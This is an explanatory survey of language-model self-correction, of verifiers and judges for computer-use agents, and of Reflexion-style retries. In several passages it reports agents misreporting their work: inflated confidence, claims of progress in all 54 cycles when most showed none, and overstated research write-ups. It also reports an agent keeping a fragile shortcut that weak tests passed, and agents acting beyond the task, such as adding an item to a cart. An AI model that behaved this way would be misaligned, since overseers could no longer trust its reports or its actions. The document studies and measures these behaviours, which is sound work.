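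An unfair design can still produce a useful system, but it can't show that revision improved on the model's best first effort. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 in which a prompted model achieved that improvement on general tasks with only its own feedback. Besides RCI and Self-Refine, they criticise an experiment on harmful responses in which only the revision prompt asked the model to avoid harm. They list RCI's use of labels under "computer tasks", which is misleading because RCI used the labels to steer its reasoning experiments, not its agent on MiniWoB++.

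The same problem may affect the largest gain in Zhang's table, which starts from 17.4% accuracy on grade-school maths, a very low score for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang also reports 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 83.6% before any revision in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024). The setups differ, and Zhang's runs used various prompts and length limits, so the first answers may reflect these more than the models' maths ability. A second pass can then look valuable because it gives the model another chance to do work that the first prompt discouraged.

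### How the request is worded

Liu and colleagues think Huang and colleagues were too pessimistic, partly because of the review prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In their example, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly picks "field". When told to find problems, it replies that snakes also live in forests, and when told to improve its answer, it switches to "tropical forest". When it is instead given a neutral prompt to verify whether "field" is the most appropriate answer, it keeps "field".

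One study tested three sets of prompts on four models and six benchmarks. The first set asked the model to find problems with its answer. The second told it to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both words. GPT-4 averaged 89.1% before revision. Its average fell to 80.5% with the first set and 86.7% with the second, and rose to 89.7% with the third. All four models improved with the third set, by 0.6 to 1.1 points on average.

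The prompt's wording clearly matters, but here it mostly keeps revision from lowering accuracy. With the neutral prompts, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is about one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions. Liu and colleagues also report that revising an answer given without reasoning raised accuracy to 75.92%, the same as asking for reasoning at the start. By the equal-compute standard, the extra calls improved accuracy very little, and the paper doesn't compare them with a majority vote.

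Their other explanation is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it made GPT-3.5 worse at correcting itself and had little effect on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had used a temperature of 1 for both models, so some of GPT-3.5's losses may come from this. Temperature can't explain all the losses they found, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy when run at zero.

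Zhang repeated the wording test on 11 newer models, which all revised fixed first answers to the BoolQ questions. Two of the five instructions pushed the model to keep its answer, two pushed it to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and the stronger instructions to switch turned more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. So the gain that Liu and colleagues found with neutral wording doesn't hold everywhere.

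### Errors that a second look can find

Some mistakes are much easier to find than to avoid. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. Producing the list is hard, but the model can check each name separately, which is easier. Self-correction can work on such tasks without outside help.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for more tasks of this sort. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one takes only a pass through the clauses. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. For each of five models, revision changed a right answer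 to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all puzzles.

These are the best results for intrinsic self-correction in recent work. However, the review prompt told the model to check each clause one by one, while the first prompt asked only for an assignment that satisfied all of them. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review added no new facts about the puzzle, but they didn't test a first prompt with the same checklist. They also left majority voting to future work. In practice, there is no need to ask a language model to check a SAT solution, because a very short program does it perfectly.

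On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, revision helped more when answers were easier to check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy answers were to check for each of 23 task types, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Revision raised scores by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations. Initial accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), which is consistent with the formula because recovery and harm rates differ from task to task. Low accuracy alone is a poor reason to add a revision step, since the model may lack the ability to do the task. Mistral Large, for instance, scored close to zero on the word game Wordle both with and without revision.

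A small net gain can also hide many changes in both directions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but made correct answers wrong on 9.3%. Its harm rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 27%.

Changes like these look rather like answering again from scratch. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with five models, mostly from 2024, and with human volunteers. The models and volunteers answered once, then saw their answer again and could revise it. On a multiple-choice maths benchmark, revision was no better than fresh sampling for any of the models, while the human average rose from 83% to 88%. When the task was to guess the star rating behind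 a film review, every model's revised guesses were further from the true rating, while people's were closer. People revised less often than the models, and a larger share of their changes were improvements.

Tao and colleagues argue that without outside information, rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. This seems too strong as a general rule, because their human volunteers improved without outside information. In a SAT puzzle, the formula already determines which assignments are right, but a model can still learn something by doing a check it hadn't done before. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that these models seldom did such checks well on these tasks.

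Models may also overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open models without special training in reasoning. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors were presented as someone else's. This somewhat supports reviewing work in a fresh context, though the figure may not apply to reasoning models.

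A model can fail to explain its mistake even after someone else has found it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their wrong answers together with the correct ones. Each model had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the question again with only the hint. The average gain was 4.4%. Only wrong answers were retried, so the harm rate was zero by design and the result could hardly have been negative. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many were repetitive or strayed from the problem. The results may not apply to large models.

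### A bar against needless change

The evidence favours accepting a revision when first answers are often wrong, the mistakes are easy to spot on review, and the prompt doesn't imply that there must be a mistake. The model also needs a reason to leave good work alone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one-word clues in the game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate, which a builder can measure without labels, as a sign that the prompt needs work.

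One remedy is to keep the first answer by default. For arithmetic, Zhang used a prompt that told the model to act as a verifier and keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. This rule can be too strict. With it, OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 of 1,319 problems right before and after the review, so the second pass used extra computation without correcting any answers.

Another remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to pick out these answers from signs in the first response, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. A gate runs before the review, so skipping a review also saves compute. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with a gate. A gate can also block useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B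 left accuracy at 56.1%, while accepting every revision would have given 83.7%.

Zhang therefore also tried choosing one of three policies for each pair of model and benchmark: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or use the gate. The chosen policy did at least as well as the first answers in 72 of the 82 pairs. It did worse in the other ten, so a policy chosen on one set of questions can fail on another.

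Zhang acknowledges that the gains may be overstated, because for many of the gates the surviving records don't show that the test questions were separate from those used to make choices about the gate. Zhang also notes that the models ran with different prompts and length limits, and that the study includes no commercial frontier models. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, although the trained gate can run without labeled answers.

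### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models already check and revise their work while thinking, before they answer, so a separate review should add less. Recent results mostly fit this. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points on the open-answer questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 5.2. Tao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on the maths questions but got slightly worse on questions about time, and they report the same pattern for GPT-5.2.

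Zhang's results for five smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 are more mixed. All five improved on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and all five got worse on BoolQ. This may be because arithmetic is easier to check than a reading of a passage. Some models may also have reached their length limit before finishing their first attempt, in which case a second pass partly makes up for the unfinished first one. Another reasoning model in the study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reached its limit in 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at GSM8K.

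The most recent test on frontier models is closer to an agent's work. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models 58 engineering decisions about systems that run language models. For each decision, the agent reads files with tools, sees a simulator's recommendation, and picks one of four designs. The simulator has a deliberate flaw that makes its recommendation wrong in half of the cases. In the other half, the recommended design is still the best one. An agent that always trusts the simulator therefore scores 50%, and one that always rejects its recommendation scores at most 50%.

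After the first choice, the agent had to review it and name any flaw that mattered. It received no new evidence but could open files it had skipped. This second look at a hard decision helped some frontier models and harmed others. Even the strongest models sometimes rejected a sound recommendation at first, and the review helped them return to it. Several other models made new errors, and finding the flaw didn't guarantee the right choice. Often the review mainly changed how willing a model was to trust the simulator and did little to improve its judgment of when to trust it.

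Whether revision helps an agent also depends on how often the agent already succeeds. Claude Fable 5 completes 86.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, so a revision step would need a recovery rate more than six times its harm rate to break even. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completes 41.7% of the longer OSWorld 2.0 workflows, where a recovery rate of about 0.7 times the harm rate would be enough. The fine-tuned WebShop agent fell below break-even, doing far worse when it criticised its own actions.

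These break-even points give equal weight to repairing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. That is reasonable for quiz questions, but an agent does more damage by replacing a correct payment with a wrong one than by leaving a mistake in a draft. Zhang proposes giving harm a greater weight, though the experiments don't test this. If spoiling a right answer counts five times as much as repairing a wrong one, the break-even accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ falls from 87% to 56%.

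There is little direct evidence on long tasks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that research on self-correction covers single questions or short series of attempts, not agents that grade their own progress over a long run. In a long run, an agent may also recover from an error by carrying on, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) warns that an outside intervention may interrupt the agent before it can recover.

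Unlike a model answering a quiz, an agent can check its environment for more information. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) is an agent working in a copy of the environment. Its instructions are to stop pursuing the task, check the work so far against the live application without changing anything, and return a verdict. If it finds a problem, it also supplies a corrected next step. In the email errand, such a critic could open both of Bob's messages and compare them with the draft before the agent sends it. Because the critic can collect facts that were missing from the acting model's input, this is no longer intrinsic self-correction.

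## Finding out whether the task was done

After the email agent stops, someone still has to find out whether Alice received the right message. The table lists the possible sources of that judgment, from most to least independent of the agent.

| Source of the verdict | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checker | A person who knows the task, and access to the application's data | Correct results the author didn't foresee, and faults the tests don't cover | A person's time for every task |
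| Generated checker | A model that writes the script, and the same access | The same, plus data stored where the model didn't expect it | Writing and debugging; running it is cheap |
| Judge that reads the record | Screenshots and a log of actions | Anything that never appeared on the screen | From one model call to dozens per attempt |
| Judge that inspects the computer | The machine as the agent left it | Data it can't reach | More model calls, and a machine kept available |
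| The agent's own opinion | Nothing extra | Whatever the agent misunderstood | Very little |

Two numbers describe how reliable a judge's verdicts are. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge marks as successful, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it marks as failed. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these two kinds of error. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, a judge that marks every attempt as failed is 90% accurate but has a false-negative rate of 100%.

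### Checkers written by people and by models

Researchers usually assume a benchmark's hand-written checkers are correct, so errors in them are easy to overlook. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, looked for such errors in 814 recorded attempts from OSWorld, WebArena and the phone-app benchmark AndroidWorld. Their judge disagreed with the official label on 81 attempts. A model from a different family, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the judge on 51 of these and with the official label on 20, and was unsure about the rest. If the 51 are real errors, at least 6% of the official labels are wrong, though this estimate relies on one model agreeing with another.

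*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that passed faulty work. The task, from a set of command-line jobs called Terminal-Bench, asks for a fast function that finds the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix. The two correctness tests reset the random seed to the same value, so together they try only one matrix of each size. The speed test generates a hundred more per size but doesn't check the answers. The agent's solution used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails when some entries are vastly larger than others, because rounding turns a small difference into zero. A search through 4,083 matrices found a case where this happens. The paper calls the solution reward hacking, which seems harsh, since the agent was mainly optimising for the speed the task asked for. But the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and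 kept the shortcut.

Generated checkers save the labour of writing such tests, but they need debugging. When Wei and colleagues ran theirs on 450 calibration tasks, the checkers for 76 tasks were faulty, and the system repaired 68 of them. On 120 other tasks, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with human verdicts from 85.2% to about 94% (113 tasks). A judge that used the same checklist and could request screenshots agreed with people on only 95 of the 120 tasks. It missed errors that are tiny on the screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The comparison somewhat favours the checkers, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that needed visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

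A checker that a model writes in a single attempt is much worse. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this on OSWorld by having a model write one script per task, with full access to the machine but no prior look at the application. The scripts wrongly passed 25.9% of failed attempts, only slightly better than the 27.9% for a judge that saw only the last screenshot. Some scripts looked for the data in the wrong place.

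Even a script that checks the right place has to allow for every acceptable result. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that models can easily write a single test but have difficulty listing all the acceptable answers in advance. For instance, a checker for the email errand might require the exact text of Bob's message and fail an agent that added a polite line above it.

### The Universal Verifier

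A judge that reads the record doesn't need a script for each task, but it has to find the decisive evidence among dozens of screenshots. WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or only the most recent ones if there are too many. WebJudge picks out the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the log of actions. The Universal Verifier, presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026), splits the work into more steps.

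First, a model writes a list of criteria, each worth some points, from the task alone. In an early version, the same model call wrote and scored the criteria, and it tended to produce criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Early criteria could also include things the user never requested. In one task, the user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. The criteria also required the ticket price and web links, so a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those extra criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Some criteria are conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a certain flight, the price criterion counts only if the flight exists.

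Next, the system rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few for each, so a detail that appears once in the middle of a long attempt can still reach the scorer. The model then scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the selected screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

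A separate step checks for side effects, because criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong. One agent, asked only to compare shipping times for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart.

Finally, the verifier gives one score for conduct and another for outcome. Conduct is a fraction:

conduct score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

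The outcome score is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in a cart, and the agent finds the right product but reaches a login page and has no password. If it reports the obstacle clearly, it gets full marks for conduct, but the outcome is a failure because the cart is empty. A builder needs the conduct score to find the agent's mistakes, while a user who wants the product cares about the outcome.

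All this took 65 model calls for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most of the calls can run at the same time.

Rosset and colleagues compared the judges with in-house experts on 140 attempts. The table shows the results for outcomes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge and underlying model | False positives | False negatives | Kappa |
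|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter but not much better, so the Universal Verifier's lead comes largely from its design. The verifier passes only about 1% of failures, but it rejects about a third of successes. The 1% would probably be higher on new attempts, because the main developer improved the verifier over 32 rounds by measuring it on these same attempts.

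The other test used 106 attempts and outside annotators, who first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's output. Against those labels, the verifier had a kappa of 0.39 and rejected 62% of the successes. The annotators then read its verdict and reasons and could change their labels, after which kappa rose to 0.63 and the share of successes rejected fell to 35%. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other relies on these later labels. Before seeing the output, the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

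Some of the changes were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, then saw from the verifier's explanation that a cheaper one was still in the results. But 31 of the 34 changed outcome labels went from success to failure, which we would also expect if annotators simply deferred to a detailed explanation. The actual false-negative rate on this set is probably between the two figures.

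The choice of judge can greatly change a published score. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier misses many successes, so 71.0% may be too low, but 90.6% is very likely too high.

### Judges that inspect the computer

A judge that sees only screenshots can't tell whether the agent saved a file if the screenshots don't show it. Two unrelated systems from October 2026, both called VeriCUA, therefore examine the machine after the agent has stopped.

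On a phone, the system by Sun, Yu and colleagues, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, first finds out which apps and databases exist. It then turns the instruction into requirements and picks a check for each, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. Fixed rules combine the findings. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but rejecting it takes two separate checks. The agent's claim that it has finished never counts as confirmation. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system abstains.

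In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The final-screenshot judge and the generated script both passed the attempt, but the phone's media store showed the extra files.

The next table shows the percentages of false positives and false negatives, in that order, for attempts by agents using Gemini 3 Flash. ScienceBoard consists of tasks in scientific desktop software. Abstentions count as failures.

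| Environment | Final-screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA (Sun, Yu and colleagues) | Share VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4 / 30.3 | 16.9 / 15.2 | 7.7 / 12.1 | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9 / 25.0 | 25.9 / 21.9 | 13.9 / 28.7 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8 / 40.0 | 21.7 / 27.5 | 5.4 / 40.0 | 70% |

Inspection cut false positives by half or more in every environment. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard it also missed more successes than the script did, partly because of the abstentions. The OSWorld false-positive count may be too high, since the paper estimates that the official checker was wrong in about 18 of the 28 cases. But a judge that sees one screenshot is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't include anything like the Universal Verifier.

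Much of the benefit comes from access to stored data. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of attempts when it could only look at the screen, and on 82% when it could also query files and databases, with no additional false positives. On an early set of phone tasks, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script.

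The advantage mostly disappears when there is only a recording to examine. On 1,019 attempts with human labels, VeriCUA reached 87.2% accuracy, while a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7%. On the 284 hardest attempts, VeriCUA was ahead by less than a percentage point. It ran on a cheaper model but used over 300,000 tokens per recording.

The other system comes from *VeriCUA*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), mainly at Southwest Jiaotong and Tsinghua universities. They trained a small judge model with 4 billion parameters to decide what to inspect and when to stop. The judge writes a few criteria and marks each as met, failed or uncertain. If none has failed but some are uncertain, it sends the uncertain ones to a second model, the probe, which clicks through the application to check them. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

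Its training reward is 1 for a correct verdict from the screenshots alone and 0.7 for a correct verdict after an inspection. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 without an inspection and 0.3 with one, and failing to reach a verdict costs 1. Leaving out that last case, suppose the judge would be right with probability *p* from the screenshots and *q* after inspecting. The expected rewards are then 1.7*p* − 0.7 and *q* − 0.3, so inspection is worthwhile when:

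q > 1.7p − 0.4

A judge with 70% confidence should inspect if doing so would raise its confidence above 79%. Once its confidence is above about 82%, even a perfect inspection isn't worthwhile.

On 414 OSWorld attempts, the small trained judge agreed with the official checker 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with it. GPT-5.4, without special training, reached 81.9% with the same probe, so the small judge's advantage on desktop tasks is its lower cost. On phone tasks, the small judge did better than GPT-5.4 (77.5% versus 64.0%), although it was trained only on OSWorld. No judge exceeded 63% on a hard set of web tasks.

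Wang and colleagues don't report false positives and false negatives separately, so these results don't show which kind of error inspection prevents. They also kept only attempts that ended the same way in six re-runs, which probably removed some difficult cases. For these reasons, the two VeriCUAs' OSWorld figures aren't comparable.

A judge that can click around may change what it is supposed to examine. For example, opening a message in a real inbox marks it as read. Wang and colleagues tell the probe not to modify anything, while Sun, Yu and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read commands, which is safer.

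### Refuting claims while the agent works

An agent can still correct its work if it receives the verdict before it stops. In November 2026, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* described a system in which the agent submits claims as it works. The system checks them in the background and returns any refutation, with a counterexample, the next time the agent contacts it. On two of the three benchmarks below, an agent that tries to finish without a completed check of its final claim has to continue, up to three times.

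Six model roles, each with its own instructions, share the checking. When the system judges a finished attempt, one role extracts claims from the record. A second role turns each claim into conditions to check. For the final claim, this role derives the conditions from the task and the starting state without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine success as "the tests I wrote pass". A third role looks for conditions that are too loose or too strict. The other three propose a check, run it and review the result. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, and it never counts a crashed check as a pass.

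In the experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent ran with GPT-5.6 Luna, once alone and once with the verifier, which used the same model in every role. FrontierMath consists of very difficult maths problems, and in CyberGym the agent must produce inputs that crash vulnerable software.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
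| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, both runs first got the same wrong number, which differed from the right one by about a quadrillionth. A numerical check couldn't distinguish the two numbers, but the verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

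The results are promising but preliminary. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still occur about one time in twenty, and the FrontierMath sample is tiny. The verifier also made runs about ten times slower, and the agent working alone didn't get extra attempts to compensate. Some of the gain may come from giving the agent more time and not letting it stop early.

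The same verifier also had to pick the best of five recorded attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. Two of its mistakes came from circular evidence. In one, a database-recovery task, it checked the agent's answer against the database that the agent had repaired. A stronger model in the same roles made the same error. Separating the roles doesn't help if all of them rely on something the agent produced.

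### The agent's own opinion

Asking the agent whether it did the task takes almost no effort, but its answer contains little information. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote a code change, then another copy read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second copy could explore the code but not run it.

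| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure. Guessing would give 50%. Weak separation between successes and failures is a bigger problem than the overconfidence, because a builder can subtract a constant from estimates that are uniformly too high but can't recover information that isn't in them.

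OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so some of these solutions marked as failures may have been correct. But broken tasks can't explain the whole gap, because even if Gemini had solved all of them correctly, its success rate would be about 52%.

Asking the model to look for bugs helped a little, lowering the share of failures that received a confident estimate from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates fell uniformly, and a simple statistical correction worked better. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for failures than for successes, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Estimates made during the work didn't help separate successes from failures either. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

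Models are similarly optimistic in other kinds of work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), which studied agents that act in physical settings, found that eight models lowered their forecasts as the work went on but, when they stopped, still overestimated how much they had completed. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that models doing research overstated their results in their write-ups.

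#### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for self-judgement depends on a model recognising good work more easily than it can produce it, as with the SAT puzzles. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a factual form of the gap, in which a model picks out a name that it couldn't recall.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found such a gap when three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This is evidence that they can check their own work, though beating that baseline is a modest standard.

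Checking a task can also be harder than doing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares a task with many right answers to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit even though its exact edge is hard to define. Many office tasks are like this. A report can be summarised acceptably in many ways, and writing a decent summary can be easier than deciding whether a borderline one is good enough.

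#### Do models favour their own work?

Models often prefer their own output when they act as judges, but it depends on what they are judging. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models recognised and preferred their own texts, and better recognition went with stronger preference. This preference isn't always a bias, because the model's own text may be better. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell the difference.

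*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) concludes that models' bias towards their own work is clearest when they score free-form writing. Its own test of four models showed little or no bias on revisions with requirements that a program could check. It also cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which repeated self-refinement made the bias stronger. In the coding experiment, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than other models' changes, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. All the models were overconfident about both their own and other models' changes, so favouritism isn't the main reason for their overconfidence.

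*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a small pilot with one frontier agent, gives the clearest recent example of an agent reporting progress it hadn't made. The agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users that it couldn't see determined whether each change had helped. It reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent itself decided which changes to keep, it accepted all of them, and the product ended up 19% below its best version.

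A better judge doesn't help much when it can't see the evidence of whether the task was done. On one task, a strong separate judge read the full product and every change, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse. On another task, where the product itself showed whether the work was done, the same judge made no such mistakes.

### Measuring a verdict before relying on it

The error rates above were measured on particular agents and tasks, so builders have to measure the judge's error rate on their own. The first step is to have people label a sample of real attempts as successes or failures. The labellers should work from the final state of the application where they can, and they mustn't see the judge's verdict first. At least two people should label each attempt, because they will disagree on some. The annotators' first verdicts differed on 22 of the 106 web attempts described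 above.

The sample needs plenty of failures, especially ones where the agent claimed success. Failures in which the agent ran out of steps are too easy, because a judge can get them right without understanding the task. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of labelled web attempts, 94% of the attempts that went over their step limit were failures. Even if a judge makes no false positives on *n* failures, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 5% when *n* is 60. If the builder adjusts the judge's instructions after looking at the results, the final measurement needs attempts that weren't used to make the adjustments.

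Both error rates then go into a formula for how often a pass is right, given the agent's success rate *s*:

share of passes that are right = s × (1 − FNR) / [s × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR]

FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. On OSWorld, where the agent succeeded 44% of the time, 68% of the final-screenshot judge's passes are right. If the same judge graded an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, only 23% of its passes would be right. With Sun, Yu and colleagues' VeriCUA, the figures would be 80% and 36%, so even a good judge's passes are mostly wrong when success is rare.

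The builder should also break the rates down by type of task, at least separating tasks whose result is visible on the screen from those whose result isn't. If the judge can abstain, the builder should count abstentions separately and have a person review them. Running the judge several times on the same sample is worthwhile, since the Universal Verifier's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical instructions.

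A judge's measured error rate goes out of date when the agent changes. Rosset and colleagues compared the standard judge for the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web with the Universal Verifier on two agents. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are correct, the standard judge passed 23% of the failures of Fara-7B, a small model, and 49% of GPT-5's. Although a stronger agent fails less often, its failures seem harder to distinguish from successes.

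## Trying again with a written reflection

When a checker or judge rejects an attempt, the agent can start the task again, but it may repeat the mistake because a language model has no access to an earlier attempt unless a program puts a record of it in the model's input. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes an account of each failure and reads it before the next attempt. The method did well on several benchmarks, and many later agents use some version of it. But it also gives the agent more attempts and a verdict on each one, which can raise the success rate without any reflection.

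### How Reflexion works

Reflexion divides the work into three jobs. An actor attempts the task. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded; it can be another call to the language model, a simple rule or a comparison with the correct answer. A reflection writer reads the failed attempt, the verdict and any earlier reflections, then writes what went wrong and what to do next time. The loop runs as follows:

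1. The actor attempts the task with the stored reflections in its prompt.
2. The evaluator returns a verdict, and the loop stops if it is a pass.
3. After a fail, the reflection writer adds a new reflection to the memory.
4. The environment returns to its starting state and the actor tries again.

The memory usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections, since the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. The model's weights don't change. A verdict of "fail" doesn't identify which of thirty actions caused the failure, so the model tries to work that out in the reflection. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

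In an example from ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it plans to find the mug and then the lamp, and it starts by searching the drawers. It eventually reaches desk 1, which has both a mug and a lamp on it, and takes the mug. It then goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp, wrongly concludes that it has found one there, and tries twice to switch it on. Neither try has any effect, and the attempt fails.

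In its reflection, the model writes that it failed because it did not look for the lamp first. The reflection also includes the lamp's location, desk 1, and a plan to go there. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

The diagnosis is doubtful, since both objects were on the same desk and the agent only had to use the lamp while at the desk. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location. A reflection can therefore help even if it explains the failure badly, as long as it records a fact that is still true after the reset.

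### Which signal each experiment used

The ALFWorld simulator signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule. The agent reflects and restarts if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. With this rule, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, about 22 percentage points more than the agent without reflection. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the reflections themselves helped, because the agent without reflection also got extra attempts under the rule but stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

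On HotpotQA, the evaluator accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the true one. The agent could retry until its answer matched or it had failed three times in a row. Because this oracle label stopped the agent once it was right, a retry could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With GPT-4 and a Wikipedia search tool, accuracy on 100 questions rose from 39% to 51%. In another version, the agent received the relevant passages at the start, and adding a reflection improved accuracy by eight points more than only showing the agent its last attempt.

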